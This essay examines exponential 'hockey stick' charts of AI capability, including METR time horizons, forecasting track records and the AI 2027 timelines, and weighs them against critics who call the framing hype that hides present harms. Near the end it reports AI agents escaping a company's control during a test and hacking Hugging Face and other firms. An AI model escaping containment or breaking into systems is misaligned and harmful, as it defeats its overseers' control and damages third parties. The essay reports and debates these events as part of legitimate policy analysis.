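# AI hype and the "hockey stick" capability graph: how the framing shapes public and institutional priorities

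## What the hockey-stick graph is and where it came from

A hockey-stick graph is a line chart that looks flat for a long time and then turns steeply upward. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the line usually shows what AI systems can do or how much compute (computing power) developers use to train and run them. Companies show these charts to customers and investors, campaigners show them to legislators, and researchers who fear a catastrophe cite them as a reason to hurry. Whether such a chart justifies a change in priorities depends on how these charts work as well as on AI itself.

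The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR plots the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years.

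### Kinds of growth, and two ways to draw them

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal period, and exponentially if it grows by the same factor. The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity starts at x₀ and doubles every d months, it reaches x₀ · 2^(t/d) after t months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year.

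A doubling time of seven months means growth by a factor of 3.3 a year, and one of 3.6 months means a factor of 10. Both doubling times come from METR. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-estimate with more tasks, gives a doubling time for models since 2024 of 109 days, or 3.6 months, on the original data and 89 days on the new data. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so over three years a seven-month doubling time multiplies the quantity by about 35 and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 1,000.

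Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal factors on a logarithmic axis, so the step from 10 to 100 on a logarithmic axis is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. The table shows an invented series that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months. It gives the series' height on each kind of chart as a share of the full height, with the logarithmic axis running from 1 to 1,024.

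| Months from the start | Value | Height, linear axis | Height, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 4 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 28 | 16 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 42 | 64 | 6.3% | 60% |
| 56 | 256 | 25% | 80% |
| 70 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

Exponential growth looks like a hockey stick on a linear scale and a straight line on a logarithmic one. METR's 2025 post showed its data on both scales.

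Growth can also be faster than exponential, in which case the doubling time shrinks and the line curves upward even on a logarithmic axis. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, got such a line when he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

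A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts out like an exponential, slows after its inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling L, a steepness k and an inflection point at time t₀, the formula is x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). Dividing that by the exponential it starts out as, L · e^(k(t − t₀)), gives 1 − x/L, so at a tenth of its ceiling the logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential. METR's estimates are far too rough to show a gap of that size. Its 2026 estimate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.

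This is why people can disagree about the ceiling even when they look at the same data. METR rejects a logistic fit in the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running table of results, because it sees no slowdown. It adds that small differences in early data would yield very different ceilings. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the inflection point had already passed.

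The general argument is older than either. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, a reply to Kurzweil, the forecaster Theodore Modis argued that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil had partly conceded this in 2001. He expected each method, such as shrinking transistors, to reach its limits and a new method to take over, keeping the overall trend exponential. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether a new method arrives when an old one flattens, and no curve fit can determine that.

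### Why the stick bends

On a linear chart, an exponential curve seems to lift off at around one tenth of its final height. It passes that mark about 3.3 doublings before the last point, since 2^3.3 is about 10. That is 23 months before the last point at a seven-month doubling time and 12 months at 3.6 months, whatever date the chart ends on. A curve with a seven-month doubling time that ends in March 2025 therefore seems to lift off around April 2023. If the chart ends in March 2023 instead, the apparent lift-off moves to April 2021, even though the growth rate is the same.

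Kurzweil has written of a "knee of the curve", beyond which growth becomes explosive. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objected that exponential curves have no knees, because the apparent knee moves when the curve is redrawn at another scale and always appears near the right edge. The writer Kevin Kelly made much the same objection on his blog, The Technium, noting that the apparent take-off will always be "just about now".

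Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that equal doublings can have unequal consequences. When the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve looked just as it had when the network was tiny, but the effect on the world was far larger. He has a point, since a linear axis is sensible if consequences depend on the absolute amount. Doubling an AI's time horizon from four-minute tasks to eight-minute tasks changes hardly anyone's job, while doubling it from one working week to two might change a good many. But the evidence for a turning point has to come from facts about work, such as how long real projects take, because steady doubling produces a bend on a linear axis whether or not there is a turning point.

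A linear chart also hides whether growth has sped up, because the curve bends upward whether the doubling time is constant, shrinking or slowly lengthening. On a logarithmic axis, the line is straight in the first case, steepens in the second and flattens in the third. METR's data has had a steeper slope on that axis since 2024, which reflects a shorter doubling time and not the choice of axis.

Experiments from the COVID-19 pandemic give mixed evidence on whether a graph's scale affects how readers respond to it. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed people the number of deaths on a linear or logarithmic scale. Those who saw the logarithmic scale understood the course of the pandemic less well, predicted it less accurately and preferred different policies. But in *Anticipating trajectories of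 exponential growth*, the logarithmic scale helped participants predict the course of an epidemic. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, the scale made no difference to support for confinement. None of these experiments used charts of AI, so it is plausible but unproven that the scale affects opinion about AI.

### Earlier hockey sticks

The earliest use of the "hockey stick" phrase listed in Word Spy's dictionary entry *hockey-stick curve* dates from 1965 and describes how cushioning materials respond to stress. By 1997 the trade press was applying it to the market for internet commerce. In business plans it came to mean a forecast that was not much trusted. *Hockey Stick Projections*, a glossary entry from the investor association ILPA, notes that entrepreneurs often draw such charts to impress potential investors. Finance staff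 at Microsoft use "hockey stick on wheels" for a team that returns each year with the same forecast pushed back by a year, according to the company's *Microspeak* (2025).

In Chicago Booth's *The Elusive Hockey-Stick Sales Curve*, Waverly Deutsch of the University of Chicago compared the forecasts with actual results. Most of the early-stage plans she saw had revenue reaching $50 million or more within four or five years. In survey data on 1,007 American companies that started in 2004, almost none with outside equity, average revenue among the survivors levelled out just under $900,000. Even the 70 fastest growers peaked below $2.5 million. Hockey-stick growth is possible but very rare. Groupon, founded in 2008, reached a billion dollars in four years.

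Climate science made the phrase famous. In 1998 and 1999 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published reconstructions of past temperatures in the northern hemisphere, the second covering a thousand years. The result showed a long, slow cooling followed by a sharp rise in the twentieth century, and the climatologist Jerry Mahlman popularised the name "hockey stick" for it. The chart became a focus of political controversy. Its bend marks a reversal in the data, from slight cooling to warming. In a sales plan, by contrast, the steep part lies in the future, and in an exponential curve the apparent bend comes from the scale of the axis.

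Most technology charts have shown exponential growth. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in the mid-1970s he revised the doubling time to 24 months, or growth of about 1.4 times a year. Moore's law held for decades, partly because the industry treated it as a target. In the mid-1990s Mary Meeker, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, began publishing reports full of charts of internet growth. In *2015 Internet Trends*, Meeker (2015) counted 35 million users in 1995 and more than 2.8 billion twenty years later, a doubling about every 38 months, and noted that growth was slowing. She returned in May 2025 with a 340-page report on AI, according to *Venture capitalist Mary Meeker revives her trend reports*.

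Kurzweil turned the shape into a law, the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each stage of technology helps build the next, so progress accelerates. From this he concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This larger claim rests on "years of progress", which, unlike computer speed per dollar, has no agreed unit of measurement.

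The first widely noticed chart of this kind about modern AI plotted an input, computing power. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold, compared with the sevenfold growth Moore's law would have given. OpenAI cautioned that past trends could not show how long this one would last. It also used the chart to call for immediate work on safety and malicious use, ask policymakers to consider more funding for academic research, and invite readers to apply for jobs.

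METR's chart shifted the measure from what goes into AI models to what they can do. For the paper behind it, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed humans and AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in software. They put the time horizon of the best models of early 2025 at around 50 minutes. The chart then spread well beyond the people who test AI. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes optimists citing it as proof that human-level AI is near, safety campaigners citing it as a warning, and chief executives changing strategy over it. The chart does not measure job losses or the odds of an AI takeover.

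### Hype, forecasts and two kinds of harm

Hype means claims that overstate what a technology does or will soon do, and the attention those claims generate. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines it more strictly, as any claim about AI performance that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Vocabulary alone can create hype. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, object to words such as "reasoning" because they suggest a human ability to the public, while the speaker can fall back on a narrow technical meaning.

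*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) turns METR's seven-month doubling in task length into a claim that AI systems become "over three times more capable each year" and will be about 5,000 times more capable than the 2023 model GPT-4 by 2030. No one has defined a unit in which a task three times as long takes three times the capability. The paper does concede that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

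A bold forecast is different from hype, and it may prove right or even too timid. In 1995 Meeker predicted that 7% of the world's population would be online by 2010, and the actual share was 29%, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. The useful test for hype is whether a claim went beyond the evidence available at the time. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2017 that self-driving cars were achievable "right now". That was an overstatement in 2017, regardless of any later progress. Kwa and colleagues made a conditional forecast that AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real work.

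Accusations of hype can also be wrong. Thais wrote in 2024 that language models were "perhaps of limited practical utility". By METR's revised figures, the time horizon rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

Present harms are the damage that people attribute to AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, unsafe advice, surveillance, lost work and pollution. One of Thais's examples is the gender and racial bias that outside researchers found in commercial facial recognition. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that future AI causes mass death, loss of human control or human extinction. Kwa and colleagues write that this could come from AI that develops biological or nuclear weapons on its own, or from AI that copies itself and adapts outside human control. Investigators can document present harms case by case, but arguments about catastrophic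 risk have to rely on extrapolation, so they depend much more on the curve.

People hold roughly three views of the AI curve. Some think it is real and that preparing for far more capable AI should come before most other things. Others think it is a sales device that draws attention away from the people AI is harming now. A third group thinks capability is rising fast but society will change much more slowly, at the pace of firms, laws and habits.

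## The case that the curve is real and should set priorities

The argument for letting the curve set priorities is mostly about timing. AI capability has risen steadily for years, and people keep underestimating the rise. Parliaments and agencies act so slowly that they have to start while the line on a linear chart still looks flat. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to the moment before a tsunami when the sea draws back and most people on the beach carry on as before.

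By late 2026 some holders of this view thought the sharp rise in AI capability was close. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at the developer Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in response, "We are running out of time." In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he fears recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.

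### A law that takes 18 months to start

Suppose a legislature passes a law on advanced AI whose duties begin 18 months later. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(18/7), or about six, before anyone has to comply. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(18/3.6), or 32. If the best AI can handle 12-hour tasks when the law passes, then by the time the duties begin it can handle 71-hour tasks (nearly two working weeks) at the slower rate and 384-hour tasks (almost ten working weeks) at the faster rate.

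A legislator who extends the curve as a straight line will miss most of this growth. At the faster rate, the time horizon rose from six hours to 12 over the last 3.6 months. Adding six hours for each of the next five periods gives 42 hours, about a ninth of the 384 hours that steady doubling gives.

A Substack explainer, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, concludes that policymakers should watch the slope more than the current point, since it hardly matters whether a model's time horizon is 12 hours or 16. That four-hour difference does matter little, because it shifts later dates by about six weeks at a 3.6-month doubling time, but the actual uncertainty is larger. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a range that spans 13 months of growth at the same doubling time.

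The delay also matters more for some laws than for others. A duty to publish safety tests applies to whatever models exist when it takes effect, however capable they are, but a rule that names particular tests or capability thresholds may be out of date by then. The arithmetic therefore supports starting early and letting regulators revise the details more than it supports any particular threshold.

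### A Keeling Curve for AI

In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* (2026), Jacob Steinhardt of the AI evaluation group Transluce sees METR's time horizons as an AI counterpart to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that Charles David Keeling began in Hawaii in 1958. Steinhardt calls carbon dioxide monitoring the foundation of modern climate policy. He thinks public measurements like these can show governments how fast a problem is growing and help them decide where to set thresholds.

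He also points out that the comparison is weaker in one respect: carbon dioxide was a natural thing to measure because scientists understood how emissions cause warming, and AI has no equally obvious quantity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add that the Keeling Curve shows a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a set of tasks. They don't dispute that the estimates have grown exponentially.

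Steinhardt's other examples suggest that a trend line is not enough on its own. Satellite images made methane leaks visible and traceable to particular operators, who now repair major leaks within days of detection. He thinks cheap wind and solar power probably did more than anything else to cut emissions. METR's chart can alert governments, as the Keeling Curve did, but inspectors can't use it to identify which company has done something wrong. Steinhardt also wants measurements for that purpose, including of deception and of chatbots that reinforce delusions, so his version of the argument does not require ignoring present harms.

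### Who underrated the last 18 months

Whether people underrate the curve can be tested by checking past forecasts against what happened. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, did this informally in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared 18 months of progress with forecasts from AI researchers, company leaders, the public, himself and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. He took figures from an article he had published in March 2025, added forecasts from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined that August, and compared them with the latest results.

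| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
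| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders mostly expected it to be too fast, though Todd thinks they were only a little off, since what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18. Among Todd's own formal forecasts, the results of three fell within his stated ranges, and two forecasts were much too slow. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

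Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also read benchmark scores linearly. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%. Todd made this mistake while arguing for rapid progress, so it is easy to believe that legislators make it too.

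Still, Todd is judging forecasts about his own field that he selected himself, and the result supports a position he already held. Most of his questions depended on whether the fast trend would continue, so a forecaster who got that wrong would miss several at once. The misses are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. The questions are also weighted towards benchmarks and revenue, where growth has been fastest. The cautious forecasters were right about the wider economy. Most of them, like Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

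Other forecasting records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a separate survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%; the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and fairly close on most of the rest. The phrase "almost everyone" is therefore too strong, at least for 2025.

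Some people who follow AI closely have also expected too much. Greenblatt (2025) describes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps with eight-hour time horizons by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. In 2026 forecasts were again too low. Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by early March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

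Todd is also rather lenient toward company leaders. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a forecast that comes true a year late overstated task length tenfold at its deadline. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks four of its five settled predictions as missed. The four include Anthropic's Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. A missed deadline doesn't show how late the predicted advance arrived. The site also collects the most prominent predictions, which aren't a representative sample but are the ones the public heard.

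### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

The biggest forecasting misses were in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) cites this in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* as a sign that the forecasting record favours the people he affectionately calls crazy over many of their critics.

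Todd reports a forecast that missed by even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. These are famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, AI produced a computer-checked proof that appears to solve one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd himself had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

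In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Others have since verified the proof independently, and Williams thinks it may be the biggest advance in mathematics in a century.

These proofs avoid a common objection to benchmark scores, that a model may have seen the answers in training, because nobody had the answers to these problems. The proofs also came decades before most experts expected them, which is a clear case of underrating AI.

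But mathematics suits AI unusually well. A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can train a model on a huge number of problems and reward correct solutions. Progress looks slower where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A handful of proofs makes a fast trend more believable, but it can't establish a doubling time or show how fast AI is improving outside mathematics.

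### AI 2027 and its moving dates

AI 2027 is the best-known attempt to put dates on the curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. During 2025, the company's coding agents work more and more like employees. By the end of 2026, AI makes the software side of that research 1.9 times as fast. During 2027, the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

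*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's public assessment of its own scenario, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most qualitative predictions were on track. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method, since the mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%.

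Their dates have moved in both directions since then.

| When | Pace compared with the scenario | Expected dates |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | (original scenario) | Full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027 |
| Early 2026 | About 65% | The same sequence from mid-2028 to mid-2030, if that pace continued and growth in compute and staff slowed |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | Automated Coder: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
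| November 2026 | AI-driven speed-up five months ahead | Superhuman AI Researcher likely during 2027 |

The August dates in the table are medians from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). It defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a higher bar, at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without AI researchers. Before November, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of reaching that bar before 2029.

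METR's assessment of Anthropic did the most to change the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they used it to calculate that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. They now call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

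METR's report is limited evidence on its own. METR had unusual access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR estimated an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive AI Futures forecast had put the probability of a speed-up as large as 1.7 times at under 4%. It is reasonable to revise forecasts after such a surprise, but dates that move by a year or more within months are a poor basis for planning around a particular year, and they could move back.

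The writer Ramez Naam thinks the scenario is already far off. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared it with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times those the companies observed. If real research work is the right test, the scenario's pace on benchmarks and revenue is a much weaker guide to when AI will take over that work.

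People in this camp also disagree about the METR report. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. Better AI adds research labour, but research also needs computing power for experiments. A twofold speed-up without a matching acceleration in compute rules out the strictest view, that extra labour makes little difference, but a shortage of compute could still slow progress later. Davidson adds that automating research would make progress two to three times faster even without a runaway loop, a pace he thinks is already more than society can handle.

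### From "has held" to "will hold"

A trend can persist for years and then stop, so its record alone can't show whether it will continue. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is the best-known defence of extrapolating anyway. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog and co-wrote AI 2027, accepts Modis's objection to Kurzweil that exponentials eventually flatten. The airspeed record, for example, levelled off at about 3,500 km/h. But forecasters often predict the flattening too early. Official forecasters repeatedly predicted that solar power growth would level off when it didn't, and newer AI models soon exceeded the logistic curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani had fitted to METR's data.

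Alexander proposes Lindy's Law for someone who has no idea what drives a trend. It is the rule of thumb that a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In the simplest version of the distribution he uses, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s years. He dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so its chance of ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%.

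The same formula applies to the law that takes 18 months to start. If the slower trend is dated from 2019, the chance that it ends before the law starts is 1.5/8.5, or about 18%. But the 32-fold figure depends on the faster trend, which dates only from 2024. If that trend is taken to be three years old, the chance is 1.5/4.5, or one in three. Sixfold growth during the wait is therefore more likely than 32-fold growth, though these estimates depend heavily on the start date chosen.

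We partly understand what drives the trend. One LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. Once it takes up a sizable share of the compute budget, that spending can't grow much faster than the budget. The slowdown has not shown up so far. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still gives a doubling time of three to four months since 2024.

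Time horizons may also be an unreliable measure of progress. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty for AI should rise with task length at the same rate for much longer tasks as it does for present ones. Models could keep improving steadily while growth in their time horizons speeds up or stalls. That makes it risky to use a line fitted mostly to tasks of minutes and hours to predict when AI will manage month-long tasks.

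### Right about direction, perhaps wrong about speed

Williams offers a way to accept much of this case without accepting its dates. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" which claims that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that these systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. Williams is sceptical, partly because changes this large and fast are so rare that predicting them requires extraordinary evidence. But he thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that research automation will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and the transformation more gradual. He knows of no decisive argument even for that, so he believes the chance that the superintelligence perspective is right should weigh heavily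 on collective decisions.

This argument is persuasive about direction, but many policy disputes are about speed. If AI took over most research in either 2027 or 2050, the predicted direction would be right, but the two dates call for different laws now. The demand for an immediate pause depends largely on the earlier date. Better measurement, more skilled regulators and safety research would be useful in either case, and they take years to develop. A sceptic who gives the fast case only a one in ten chance still has reason to begin that work before the evidence is conclusive, and to question an 18-month wait, even if they doubt that a pause would do more good than harm.

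## The case that the curve sells products and hides present harms

Some critics see the call to hurry as part of the industry's sales pitch. AI companies need enormous sums of money, so they benefit from telling the public that far more powerful AI is almost here, whether they promise a cure for every disease or warn of extinction. The critics say that while legislators argue about that future, the same companies pollute neighbourhoods, justify layoffs and sell unsafe products.

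The best-known version of this view is *The AI Con* (2025), a book by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The book argues that "boosters", who promise a utopia, and "doomers", who fear extinction, share an almost religious faith in the technology, according to Scroll.in's summary. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, shares much of this view. Google fired her in 2020 over a paper on the drawbacks of large language models, according to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026).

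In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published a related critique of talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else.

### Doubts about AI's abilities

Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains why people might overrate chatbots. Readers make sense of a sentence by imagining what its author meant, and they do so by reflex even when there is no author. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA did little more than turn users' statements into questions, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender thinks today's language models are more complex but still only manipulate the form of language. She also objects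 that companies infer general abilities, such as "reasoning", from a finite set of test questions, an objection that applies to nearly every chart of AI capability.

Later results have weakened the bolder doubts. AI Now wrote in 2025 that tests such as FrontierMath measure "a very narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions". It also cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, a September essay for MIT Technology Review, that the summer's mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, which others have since verified, was a major result and went beyond answering a closed-ended test question.

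In These Times' *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* summarizes Bender and Hanna's view of language models as "souped-up autocomplete". That phrase is now a poor guide to what the models can do, although Bender could still be right about how they work, since a program might prove a theorem without understanding anything. AI Now argues more modestly that a high score on a mathematics test is weak evidence that AI will cure cancer or solve climate change, and that argument has held up better.

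Much of the critics' case doesn't depend on AI being weak. A true forecast can draw attention away from pollution as easily as a false one, and a company can use either to fend off a regulator. But if the catastrophic risk is real, "distraction" isn't quite the right word, because the dispute would then be about how to divide attention between two real problems.

### What the critics think the framing does

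The critics allege several mechanisms, which need different evidence. One is that attention moves to the future, where promised benefits excuse present harms. AI Now's example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down AI's effect on the climate by arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports a similar argument made by Jensen Huang of Nvidia in 2026. He expected the world to be using a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years, but told people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful to climate science are mostly small predictive models, while the new data centres serve large language models. In both examples, the promise of AI excuses the damage, and fear of AI plays no part.

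Critics also say that authority moves to company insiders. AI Now argues that AGI talk turns people with technical skills into experts on medicine, schooling and work. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have had to fight facial recognition in classrooms. Predictions of an AI takeover of work make these fights harder, because they present the change as something that will happen to workers. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes executives as "prophets" who claim that only they can keep humanity safe from their own creations. Yet thousands of researchers and policymakers, many with no product to sell, have signed open letters asking for a pause. Alarm about catastrophe may well favour AI researchers over nurses, but the companies aren't the only ones who benefit.

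The critics also say the framing postpones regulation. AI Now argues that a race to AGI that seems to have its own momentum gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems people already use. A Tech Policy Press essay, *“AI” Hurts Consumers and Workers*, tells regulators not to believe that the technology is moving too fast for them. The critics' answer to the 18-month delay is therefore very different from that of people who trust the curve. An agency that applies existing law on negligence or consumer protection doesn't need a forecast of what AI will do next year.

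In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru makes the same case for existing liability law and calls the companies' proposals "a ploy for regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) likewise sees regulatory capture as a more immediate danger than destruction by machines.

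The charge that AI hype delays regulation is separate from the charge that it helps the industry capture regulation, and the events of 2026 fit the second better. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, complains that hype about AI's dangers benefits the industry, but admits that the latest wave got more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation. By late September there was a bipartisan safety bill, though it had stalled, and a flurry of action by states and cities. The alarm evidently did not keep regulation off the agenda, though it may have changed what kind of regulation legislators discussed. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks that America's public-interest regulators no longer function and that the doomsday coverage hides this. If he is right about the regulators, present harms would go unpunished even if nobody mentioned doomsday.

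In late July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had also hacked other companies, as Futrelle (2026) recounts in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Gebru and Bender see the Hugging Face hack as a security failure, and they argue that talk of a "rogue model" shifts blame from the company to its product. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, and not on the test environment and the managers' decisions, may end up helping the company build its legal defence.

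The concern about wording is reasonable, but the same account can describe both software that does unexpected things and a company that fails to contain it. In many places a dog's owner is liable for a bite they neither wanted nor foresaw. The wording has not deterred investigators so far. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. Futrelle himself writes of agents "escaping their supposed human masters", and he wants aggressive regulation.

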